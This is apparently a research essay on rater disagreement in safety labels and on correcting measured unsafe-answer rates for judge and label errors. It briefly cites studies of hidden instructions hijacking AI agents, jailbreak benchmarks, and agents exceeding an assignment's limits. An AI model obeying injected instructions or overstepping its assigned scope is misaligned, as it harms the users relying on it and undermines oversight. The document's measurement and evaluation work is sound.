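The left side is the loss on n separate ratings, and the bracket on the right is the loss on one soft label. If every item has the same number of ratings, the two losses summed over all items differ only by a factor of n, so the same model minimizes both. In the example, both are lowest at q = 0.4. The same algebra applies to preference pairs, with σ(gap) in place of q.

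The two methods differ when some items have more ratings than others, because an item with ten ratings then counts twice as much as an item with five. Developers who buy extra ratings for contested items would give those items more weight without meaning to, unless they divide each item's loss by its number of ratings.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that drawing one rater's label at random for each item at the start of every pass over the data gives the same expected loss as training on soft labels. In their experiments on images, this method and another that cycles through the recorded votes matched soft labels when each image had many ratings and did better when each had only a few.

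A soft label based on few ratings can be far from the view of the whole rater pool. If two of five raters say "unsafe", a 95% confidence interval for the share of the pool that would say so runs from about 12% to 77%. A model that fits 0.4 exactly has partly memorized which five people happened to rate the item. Labels that change from one training pass to the next may make this memorization harder, although the expected loss is the same. A small panel also provides more information if each rater gives a probability instead of a verdict, an option that *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes.

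### Soft labels from an AI rater

Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic published in 2022, used soft labels from an AI rater rather than a panel. The developers showed a language model a written principle and two answers, and asked which answer followed the principle better. They used the probability the language model gave each answer as the target for the reward model.

When the AI rater wrote out its reasoning first, it usually stated its choice outright, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and didn't match how often it was right. The developers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because language models trained without the limit learned to give more extreme answers. This is a severe limit. When the penalty strength β is 0.5, a target of 0.99 (a reward gap of 4.6) multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by about 9,800, while a target of 0.6 (a gap of 0.41)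 multiplies them by 2.25.

This kind of soft label records one model's confidence, which can differ widely from the share of people who would agree with the model. An AI rater could give one answer to the heroin question a probability of 99% while people split three to two.

### Do soft labels help a model recognize contested items?

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when raters disagree systematically, the distribution of their ratings is the correct target. On this view, the known benefits of soft labels, such as better calibration and less overfitting, come from training on that target. The algebra above supports this choice of target, but it doesn't show how well a model can predict disagreement on new items.

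The results so far are modest. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) compares training methods on comments in several Arabic dialects that raters had labeled for sexism. Training on soft labels or individual ratings raised the models' overall agreement with raters less than it changed which comments they agreed on. The soft-label models ranked contested comments slightly above unanimous ones, but their AUROC for this task was only 0.01 to 0.08 higher than a simple word-frequency baseline's. Asking large language models to predict the vote count, or to imitate a particular rater from a few examples, didn't reliably work better than asking for a single verdict.

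### The US–German study

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how the aggregation method affects the trained language model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The 1,761 prompt–answer pairs had 3.1 raters each on average. On about 85% of the pairs, the raters didn't all choose the same point on the scale.

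The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, all "uncensored" versions that rarely refuse. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in score after training. The last column gives the number of toxicity labels each method leaves, calculated from the researchers' description.

| Method | Change in toxicity | Labels left |
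|---|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Mean, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| One rating per item | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Full consensus | −0.039 | About 260 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement reduces toxicity 53% more than majority voting does, and that disagreement may be "an essential safety signal". But the methods also differ in how much data they keep. Ali and colleagues equalized the amount of data when comparing demographic groups and training algorithms, but don't report doing so for this comparison. Consensus filtering leaves about one-twentieth as many labels as the full set, which may alone explain its poor result.

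The amount of data probably explains much of the rest. A dataset with one rating per item contains, on average, the same mix of majority and minority views as the full dataset, yet it reduced toxicity by only 0.146. That is 0.096 less than the reduction from keeping every rating, a larger difference than the one between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote.

A rounded mean hides the disagreement completely and needs no more labels than majority voting, but it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. The mean uses information from every rater, which majority voting often couldn't do because about three raters scored each item on a five-point scale. If two raters disagree, or three raters choose three different points, there is no majority and the method picks a rating at random. This may be why majority voting did barely better than using one rating per item. The study is good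 evidence for using all the ratings that a developer has paid for, but it gives little reason to think that the improvement came from preserving disagreement.

The choice of prompts and the definition of toxicity also limit what the study shows about harm. The researchers selected prompts with gender-related keywords and defined toxicity as rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on groups. A method that reduces insults might not reduce bomb recipes or dangerous medical advice.

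Two experts checked GPT-4o-mini's toxicity scores on 50 answers and agreed with them 85% of the time, which is reasonable for a small check. But the study measures success by this single model's standard of toxicity, so it doesn't show whether the trained models suit people with different standards. A model that had learned to give answers with very little content would also score well on toxicity.

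### What the demographic results mean

Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, a figure based on an odds ratio of 0.82. If women agreed that an answer was toxic in 30% of their ratings, men would do so in about 26% of theirs. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black raters had 44% higher odds than White raters. Neither political views nor ethnicity had a significant effect on toxicity ratings.

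The researchers also trained models on ratings from one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black raters'. These differences are statistically significant but small next to the overall reduction of 0.242. The differences in emotional awareness also depend on how GPT-4o-mini scores it, so a model trained on conservatives' ratings might score higher if conservatives did the scoring.

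Agreement within each group was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity. As in DICES, most of the disagreement remains after choosing a group. To predict how particular people would judge an answer, a developer has to model individuals.

### One output or one vector per rater

A simple way to model individuals is to give each rater a separate output on a shared network. The network turns a text x into a list of numbers h(x), and rater j's output is

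P(rater j says "unsafe") = σ(wⱼ · h(x) + bⱼ)

Here bⱼ is the rater's general strictness, and the weights wⱼ represent how strongly the rater reacts to each feature of the text. During training, each rating adjusts only the shared network and the output for the rater who gave it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) builds a model like this for HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts with three ratings each. The model has outputs for only the 106 raters with at least 50 training posts.

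*You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead represents each rater by an embedding, a vector of numbers learned during training. The model multiplies this vector by a weight that depends on both the text and the rater, then adds the result to its representation of the text, so a rater's vector can matter more for some texts than for others. In a second version, the model averages vectors for the labels that the rater gave to other texts. Both versions add less than 1% to the size of the model.

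On a hate speech dataset, six models that saw only the text predicted individual raters' labels correctly 75.1% to 76.5% of the time. The version based on past labels raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.6 points, while the learned rater vectors changed it by between −1.6 and +0.7 points. On a dataset of emotions in text, the rater vectors raised accuracy by 2.5 to 7 points. Adding the rater's ID number to the text made predictions worse on both datasets.

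The difference may come from the amount of data, since the hate speech raters had labeled about 60 texts each and the emotion raters about 2,400. The number of possible labels may also matter. Hate speech labels have only two values, so an average of the two label vectors depends only on how often the rater says "hateful". The version that worked best on hate speech therefore conveys only the rater's strictness. This fits the multilevel models of DICES, in which raters differed mainly in their thresholds.

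### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, use predictions about individuals to make decisions. Their data contains 107,620 social media comments with five ratings each, from 17,280 raters who scored toxicity from 0 to 4. If a score of 1 or more counts as toxic, two raters disagree about a comment 35.9% of the time. The system works in four steps:

1. A model combines the text of a comment with a vector for each rater and vectors for the rater's demographic groups, much as a film service predicts what a viewer will like. It predicts the score that every rater would give.
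2. The developer specifies a jury, such as twelve seats split evenly between men and women.
3. The system fills the seats with raters who fit the description and averages their predicted scores. It does this 100 times with different raters.
4. The median of the 100 averages is the verdict. The system also reports how many of the juries would have decided otherwise.

The developer can vary who fills some of the jury's seats depending on the comment, for instance by including more women when the comment concerns women. The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its verdict.

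On new comments, the jury learning model's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everyone. A version given the raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81. Group membership therefore accounts for less than a third of the improvement, and individual differences for the rest. The standard classifier had its largest error, 1.12, for Black raters. Jury learning reduced this to 0.65, close to its error for other groups.

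Gordon and colleagues also tested predictions for whole panels, using 550 comments with ten ratings each. Jury learning predicted a panel's average score with an error of 0.27, against 0.41 for the standard classifier. Both comparisons would be more informative if they included a simpler method. They cite earlier work in which adding one fixed correction per rater made a standard classifier far more accurate, but they don't report how much better jury learning is than this simpler method.

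To see what juries people would choose, the researchers asked 18 content moderators to each fill twelve seats, and analyzed 16 of the resulting juries. These had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the original data. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's toxic/non-toxic decisions, mostly on comments that the raters also disagreed about more. Some of those reversals probably come from the change of model rather than the choice of jurors. Testing a jury with the same composition as the original raters would have shown how many.

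### Safety models fitted to one person

PluriHarms, in which 100 people each rated 150 prompts, tests this directly for harm ratings. Li and colleagues gave language models 100 of a person's ratings as examples and asked them to predict that person's other 50. For comparison, they gave the same models the average ratings of all 100 people. Errors are in points on the 0–100 harm scale.

| Model and method | One person's ratings | Average ratings |
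|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, examples | 19.5 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4.1, examples | 19.6 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4.1, written summary of values | 23.3 | 26.0 |
| SafetyAnalyst, a specialized safety model | 31.1 | 36.1 |

GPT-4.1 was off by 26.3 points with no examples, so average ratings barely helped. Personal ratings cut its error by about a quarter. The written summary, a list of the person's values that GPT-4.1 had inferred from the same ratings, lost much of the useful information. WildGuard, a safety classifier, was off by 40.3 points when it gave only a safe/unsafe verdict, worse than random scores (38.6). This comparison puts WildGuard at a disadvantage, because a verdict of 0 or 100 is always 50 points away from a rating of 50.

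Part of the gain from modeling each rater must come from knowing how strict that person is. The raters' average ratings had a standard deviation of about 14 points. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, correcting GPT-4.1's predictions for strictness alone would reduce its error from 25.4 to about 23 points, which is a little under half of the gain. The rest would reflect how each person reacts to particular subjects. The remaining error of nearly 20 points is still large for deciding a borderline request.

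### The cost in time and privacy

The median PluriHarms participant needed 65 minutes to rate the prompts and fill in the questionnaires, at $15 an hour. That is affordable for 100 paid raters, but few chatbot users would spend an hour rating hypothetical requests first. Li and colleagues found that with only 10 or 20 examples, predictions improved when the examples resembled the new prompt. However, they chose those examples from the 100 the person had already rated, so this method shortens the model's input without saving the rater any time.

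Models of individual raters also create a privacy problem. They predict what a particular person would say about drugs, sex, religion or politics, even on questions that person has never answered. Gordon and colleagues warn that an attacker could link such data to other records and infer private facts, such as a juror's sexual orientation. They suggest telling raters about this risk before they start and using differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no one person's data can be recovered. The noise would protect unusual raters most, but it would do so by hiding the differences that a model of individual raters is supposed to learn.

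### Should a safety standard preserve disagreement?

Barbara Plank coined the term "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) for disagreement that comes from subjectivity or from several plausible answers, and argued that developers shouldn't discard it. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank say that researchers first treated disagreement as noise and later as a signal that could improve a model's performance. They argue that it should now be treated as a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because it expresses the variety of human values. A developer would then have reason to preserve it even if doing so didn't improve the model's scores.

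They want developers to recruit raters the way survey researchers recruit respondents, release individual ratings and collect several kinds of feedback. They also propose measuring "minority regret", which is how much worse a model serves a minority than a model made for that minority would. They accept that this costs more.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that the answer depends on the task. Disagreement about how many times a name appears in a document is noise, but disagreement about whether a text is sexist is informative because raters have to draw on their own beliefs, although some of their labels will still be mistakes. They also warn against forcing agreement with detailed rules. In one study of violence on television, researchers achieved high agreement with a scheme that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same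 category as a crime series full of fights, a grouping few viewers would have agreed with.

One argument for a single standard is that people other than the user can be harmed. If a chatbot helps someone build a bomb, the victims had no say in that user's tolerance for risk. A filter fitted to each user would also be easy to manipulate, since anyone who wanted dangerous instructions could rate such requests as harmless. It would have to accept inconsistent ratings too, such as those of the PluriHarms rater who gave two similar requests about a nuclear reactor scores of 0 and 100.

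A single standard also makes a developer accountable, because users can know the rule in advance and an auditor can check whether the developer follows it. If every view counts, the developer can defend almost any answer by pointing to raters who accepted it. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a platform could use their own system to avoid taking a position and blame the jury for its decisions. They also note that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. Even if disagreement is valuable in itself, someone still has to decide which views should affect the outcome.

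Supporters of preserving disagreement can reply that a single standard still reflects someone's views. Ali and colleagues make this objection to Constitutional AI, whose developers chose the principles in advance. A common rule can also fail some people more than others. The standard toxicity classifier failed Black raters in this way, and majority labels would not have revealed it.

The argument about victims is strong for weapons but weak for the heroin question, because most of the risk there falls on the man who asks. It supports a common minimum for harm to others, but doesn't require one rule for risks to oneself. The argument about accountability applies to both cases, but it concerns the rule a developer enforces, not the data the developer keeps. Xu and colleagues themselves take courts as a model for cases that need one decision. Judges who disagree issue a binding ruling by majority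 vote and publish the dissents, which later judges can use.

### Predicting the split and acting on it

Predicting that 40% of people would call an answer unsafe doesn't settle whether a chatbot should give it. A developer could make the chatbot's behavior match the split. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small model to reproduce the spread of Americans' opinions on survey questions. On new questions, its answers were an average distance of 0.13 from the real distribution, compared with 0.22 for the untrained model. But a second model, trained on answers from a quiz show, lost its ability to write creatively. A chatbot that matched the split among raters would also refuse the same request at random 40% of the time, which neither side wants.

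A more sensible rule gives the answer unless the predicted share of objectors exceeds some threshold. Suppose each person who considers the answer unsafe loses m if the chatbot gives it, and each person who considers it safe loses c if the chatbot refuses. If s is the share who consider it unsafe, refusing causes the smaller total loss when

s × m > (1 − s) × c, or s > c / (c + m)

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%, which is majority rule. If m is four times c, the threshold is 20%, and the chatbot should refuse to give the answer that 40% object to. When disagreement comes from error, the same formula applies, but s is the probability that the answer is harmful, which a method such as Dawid–Skene estimates from the votes. When disagreement comes from values, m and c describe how much people care, which safe/unsafe labels don't record, so the developer has to set m and c.

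A majority vote before training applies a 50% threshold to every kind of harm. A developer who keeps all the ratings can instead train a model to predict them, then choose what share of raters must find a response harmful for it to count as harmful, such as 10% for weapons and 60% for advice on safer drug use. The developer can change either threshold later without collecting new labels, or use the same predictions to estimate the verdict of a chosen jury of raters.

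## How far can label errors move a measured rate of unsafe answers?

Whatever threshold a developer chooses for "unsafe", the published rate usually comes from a classifier or judge model that makes mistakes in applying it. When harmful answers are rare, a few false alarms per hundred answers can outnumber them. Developers can correct the rate with a sample of human labels, but the corrected rate still depends on the labelers' errors and on what they count as unsafe.

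### False alarms set a floor

Let θ be the true unsafe rate, Se the classifier's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The classifier flags a share Se of the harmful answers and a share 1 − Sp of the safe ones, so the expected measured rate is

m = Se × θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ) = (1 − Sp) + Jθ, where J = Se + Sp − 1

The first term is a floor, since even a model that never gives a harmful answer gets a measured rate of 1 − Sp. The slope J, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags harmful and safe answers at the same rate.

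If a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, a model with a true rate of 2% unsafe answers has a measured rate of 6.5%, and a model with a true rate of 4% has a measured rate of 8.0%. The second model gives twice as many unsafe answers, but its measured rate is only about a quarter higher. Of every 65 answers flagged for the first model, 16 are unsafe. False positives and false negatives cancel at a true rate of 20%, and above that the measured rate is too low.

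*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) tested whether instructions hidden in a text could hijack an AI agent. The original scoring rule checked only which tool the agent used, while a corrected rule also checked what the agent told the tool to do. On the same 258 runs, the attack success rate was 21.7% under the original rule and 1.2% under the corrected one. Measured against the corrected rule, the original had a specificity of about 79%. This error came from a scoring rule rather than from raters, but rater errors move a measured rate in the same way.

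False alarms also accumulate when a test makes several attempts and counts an attack as successful if any answer is flagged. If a judge flags 5% of safe answers, independently of one another, 20 safe answers will produce at least one flag 64% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that the reported success rates of several attacks fall after correction for judges' false alarms.

Errors of this kind don't change the expected order of models if J is positive and the classifier errs at the same rates on every model. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of safety across countries, randomly flipped its judge's labels in 1,000 simulations, using error rates based on observed disagreement. The resulting rankings correlated with the original at 0.93 to 0.98 on average, depending on the assumed error rates. The paper acknowledges that random flips can't show what happens when the judge errs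 more on some models than on others.

Suppose two models both give unsafe answers 2% of the time, and the classifier catches 80% of each model's unsafe answers. The first model flatly declines risky requests, and the classifier passes 99% of its safe answers. The second gives careful advice on safer drug use, which the classifier sometimes mistakes for harm, so only 95% of its safe answers pass. The measured rates of unsafe answers are 2.6% for the first model and 6.5% for the second. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) constructs a similar case, in which two equally safe systems have expected attack success rates of 46% and 60%.

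### Correcting the rate with human labels

Solving the formula for θ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

θ = (m + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Correcting the measured rate of 6.5% for the classifier's errors gives (0.065 − 0.05)/0.75, or 2%. To make this correction, a developer needs to estimate the classifier's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which is a set of answers labeled by both humans and the classifier.

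At low rates, the corrected rate depends heavily on the classifier's specificity. If the developer believes specificity is 0.95 but it is 0.94, the classifier flags 7.5% of answers, and the corrected rate is 3.3% instead of the true 2%. The formula fails when J is 0, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, because the flags then carry no information about harm.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports this problem in the automatic quality gate for an AI agent that takes food orders. The gate passed all 100 conversations in a sample, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. When the measured defect rate and the measured sensitivity are both zero, no correction can recover the true defect rate.

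Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity. It takes the classifier's rate on the full test and subtracts the average amount by which the classifier exceeds the human labels on a small sample:

estimate = classifier's rate on the full test − (classifier's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

Suppose the classifier flags 6.5% of 10,000 answers as harmful. In a random sample of 500 of them, it flags 6.6%, while people label 2.0% harmful. Subtracting the difference of 4.6 percentage points from 6.5% gives an estimated harmful rate of 1.9% for all 10,000.

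A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and adjusts it by only part of the difference between the full test and the sample:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (classifier's rate on the full test − classifier's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the classifier. The best value depends on how well the classifier's verdicts correlate with the human labels. In this example the best value is only about 0.24, because most of the classifier's flags are false alarms.

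### How many human labels does the classifier save?

A developer with 500 human labels could also skip the classifier and report the share of the labelled answers that people called harmful. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The table below applies its formulas to a true rate of 2%, a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, assuming that people label a random sample and that the classifier's rate on the full test is known exactly.

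| Method | Human labels needed for equal precision | Approximate 95% margin with 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1 | ±1.2 points |
| PPI++ | 0.8 | ±1.1 points |
| PPI | 2.6 | ±2.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.5 | ±2.6 points |

Two of the three corrections give less precise estimates than human labels alone. Of every 1,000 answers, 20 are harmful, and the classifier wrongly flags about 49 of the others. The developer has to estimate the number of false alarms accurately enough to subtract them. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the classifier would need a specificity above about 98.6% for the Rogan–Gladen correction to be more precise than human labels alone.

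Chen and colleagues prove that Rogan–Gladen always has a larger variance than PPI unless the judge is perfect, and that a well-tuned PPI++ does at least as well as either. In simulations with sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. They also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using 40 to 50 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen, and so almost uninformative, but 27 to 30 points with PPI++. Uncorrected judge scores gave narrow intervals that, in several comparisons, never contained the true rate.

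*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a Rogan–Gladen interval that allows for uncertainty in both the test set and the calibration set. In simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while uncorrected intervals almost never did, except at a few true rates. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges tested on this data was accurate enough to improve on using the same labels for direct human evaluation, although the stronger ones came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

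Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for multiple-choice questions in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They had eight models judge one another's answers, giving 56 judge–model pairs. Rogan–Gladen needed fewer human labels than direct checking for only six pairs on a text benchmark and for none on an image benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it as the judge would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 answers about 80% of these questions correctly, so a judge can be right most of the time and still miss many of the wrong answers.

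These three studies measure correctness and preference, where true rates are often near 50%. Lee and colleagues show that a judge's advantage is greatest near that rate. A judge helps less when harm is rare, so the studies probably overstate what a judge of the same accuracy would save in a safety test. A classifier can still be useful for screening large numbers of answers, but measuring the rate of unsafe answers with it also requires a substantial human-labeled sample.

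### Can one calibration set serve several tests?

Lee and colleagues still recommend Rogan–Gladen, because PPI assumes that the difference between the classifier's flag rate and people's is the same in the labelled sample as in the full test. Safety teams often fill a calibration set with harmful examples to estimate sensitivity. If half the answers in that set are harmful, the same classifier flags 42.5% of the set, 7.5 points fewer than people do. PPI then adds 7.5 points to the 6.5% measured on the full test and gives 14%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 2%, because the share of harmful answers doesn't affect the classifier's true sensitivity or specificity.

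A developer can label one set of answers and use it to correct the measured rate of every new model only if the classifier makes errors at the same rates on all of them. In the drug-advice example, both models have a true unsafe rate of 2%. If the developer corrects both measured rates with the classifier's average specificity of 0.97, the cautious model gets an impossible rate of −0.5% and the other gets 4.5%.

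*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when a judge's error rates differ between models, the resulting bias is proportional to 1/J, so it is much larger for weak judges. In a test on biology questions, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Rogan–Gladen with a shared calibration set put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right but overestimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points.

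Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a reason not to share a calibration set, but a small one does not guarantee that a shared set will compare the models correctly. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind. Checking J also requires human labels for every model, so sharing saves much less labeling than intended.

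Even a calibration set made for a particular benchmark can fail to match it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used 859 labelled responses to check the judge for a test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With those error rates, it should flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, but in the benchmark itself it flagged 11.08% of responses to ordinary prompts and 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks. The Rogan–Gladen correction would turn these into unsafe rates of −59% and −42%.

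The judge must therefore have made fewer false alarms on the benchmark than on the calibration set, possibly because the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to recognize as safe. The negative estimate reveals this mismatch, but a smaller mismatch would have produced a believable but wrong percentage.

*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, gives the Rogan–Gladen corrected figure only as a check on how much its judge's errors might matter. Because the judge flags too much, the benchmark reports the violations that software can verify as a lower bound, along with the uncorrected total.

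### What if the human labels are wrong?

All of these corrections treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that raters either agree or have a fixed procedure for resolving disagreements. To see the effect of label errors, we can consider 20,000 answers with a true unsafe rate of 5%, a classifier with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and raters who independently record the wrong label 5% of the time.

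| Truth | Reference label | Answers | Flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | 950 | 855 |
| Harmful | Safe | 50 | 45 |
| Safe | Harmful | 950 | 95 |
| Safe | Safe | 18,050 | 1,805 |

Half of the 1,900 answers labelled harmful are actually safe, because most answers are safe and even a small error rate mislabels many of them. Among those 1,900, the classifier flags 855 of the 950 harmful answers and 95 of the 950 safe ones, so its measured sensitivity is 950/1,900 = 0.5 instead of 0.9. Its measured specificity hardly changes, at 0.898.

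The classifier flags 2,800 answers, or 14%. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.14 + 0.898 − 1)/(0.5 + 0.898 − 1), or 9.5%, and PPI gives the same figure. This is almost twice the true rate, but it equals the share of answers that the raters labelled harmful.

Correcting a measured unsafe rate for the classifier's sensitivity and specificity gives the rate at which raters would apply the label "harmful", whatever the particular numbers. Both quantities are measured against the raters' labels, so the correction removes the classifier's departures from the raters' standard but doesn't change that standard. Calibrating on the crowd's labels in DICES would therefore give a very different rate from calibrating on the experts', and a larger calibration set would only narrow the interval around each rate.

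Label errors also undermine the main advantage of Rogan–Gladen. If the same raters label a calibration set in which half of the answers are harmful, the classifier's measured sensitivity and specificity are both 0.86. A developer who applies these to the measured 14% gets (0.14 + 0.86 − 1)/0.72 = 0, although the true rate is 5%. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that, with an imperfect reference, a classifier's apparent sensitivity and specificity vary with how common the harmful class is, so they no longer carry over from one test to another.

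If the developer knew the raters' error rates, they could apply the formula a second time, to the raters' labels. With 5% of labels flipped, (0.095 − 0.05)/0.90 recovers the true unsafe rate of 5%. But an assumed flip rate of 3% would give 6.9%, and 8% would give 1.8%. Choi and colleagues describe such an extension and note that it requires known human error rates and human errors that are independent of the judge's. Medical researchers have developed similar methods, including one in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* that uses the kappa between expert readers. For harm labels, differences in values also lower kappa, so this method would treat a considered minority view as a mistake.

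A flip rate of 5% may be too low. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) examined a BeaverTails file in which 11,088 distinct question-and-answer pairs appear about three times each. For 3,075 (28%), the copies have conflicting safety labels. If every pair had exactly three labels and all the conflicts were random errors, the flip rate would be about 10%. No classifier could match more than about 91% of the labels in that file, because it has to give identical texts the same label.

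### When the classifier and the raters share a blind spot

Independent errors make a classifier look worse than it is, but errors that the classifier shares with the labels can make it look better. Medical researchers have known about the second effect since at least 1990, according to *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022). *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the example of a test that detects 80% of cases, checked against a reference test that detects only half. The measured sensitivity is the correct 80% if the two tests' results are independent among patients who have the disease, but it rises to 96% if the results have a correlation of 0.4, because the tests then tend to miss the same patients.

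Safety classifiers are especially prone to this because developers often train and test them on labels from the same raters. Suppose 500 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and 200 of those give dangerous medical advice that most raters consider helpful, so the reference labels mark them as safe. Classifier A, trained on such labels, misses all 200 and catches 90% of the other 300. Classifier B, trained on labels from medical experts, catches 90% of all 500. Both wrongly flag 2% of the safe answers.

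The table includes the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct flags, FP false alarms and FN missed harmful answers.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity against the reference labels | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| True sensitivity | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| False alarms against the reference labels | 190 | 370 |
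| True false alarms | 190 | 190 |
| F1 against the reference labels | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| True F1 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

Scoring against the reference labels ranks the two classifiers in the wrong order because every dangerous medical answer that B catches counts as a false alarm. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* likewise found, in simulations of medical tests, that an imperfect reference strongly biased the difference between two tests' sensitivities or specificities only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not.

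The published unsafe rate is also wrong. Classifier A flags 4.6% of answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction lowers this to 3%, the share that the raters consider harmful, but the true rate is 5%.

A single accuracy score doesn't show which kind of error affected it. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) mathematically separates two effects: mistakes that a test shares with its reference raise its measured accuracy, while the reference's other errors lower it. A reported accuracy of 90% could therefore be too low, too high or correct by coincidence.

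Joint labeling by people and AI may create shared errors even if it makes the labels more accurate on average. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI for dental X-rays, therefore treats a reference's independence and accuracy as separate properties. Labels from new raters are more independent of the classifier, but raters without medical knowledge would still miss the same 200 answers.

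### What happens when people relabel the data?

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, relabelled part of WildGuardMix, a dataset used to train and test safety classifiers. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of its training data and used them to find prompts in the rest with a predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Six university students rated these borderline prompts on a four-point scale without seeing the original labels, and wrote one sentence on what the user wanted. The researchers reduced the ratings to harmful or safe. The final set has 1,275 prompts.

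The new labels differed from the old ones on 27.5% of prompts. The students changed 15.2% of all prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. These changes nearly cancel, so the share of harmful prompts rose by only 2.9 points. A classifier that reproduced every old label would be wrong on more than a quarter of the prompts when scored against the new labels.

The old labels may not have been mistaken. On the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled, the students' kappa was 0.55. If about half of the labels were "harmful", two students agreed on roughly 78% of prompts, only slightly more than the 72.5% on which the new labels matched the old ones. The 27.5% disagreement between new and old labels also can't be applied to WildGuardMix as a whole, because the researchers chose prompts that were hard to classify.

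To test whether the new labels were more useful, Ferrao and colleagues trained one classifier on the old labels and another on the new ones, keeping the prompts and everything else the same. The average F1 on held-out data was 0.800 with the old labels and 0.811 with the new ones. It rose to 0.822 when training also included the students' descriptions of what users wanted.

The gain from the labels alone is small and could be due to chance. Ferrao and colleagues give no interval for it, but the intervals for two of their other classifiers extend about 0.012 on either side of the average score, which is as large as the gain. The experiment suggests that the students' labels are at least as good for training. Because it changed only the training labels, it doesn't show how much a classifier's score would change if someone relabelled the test data.

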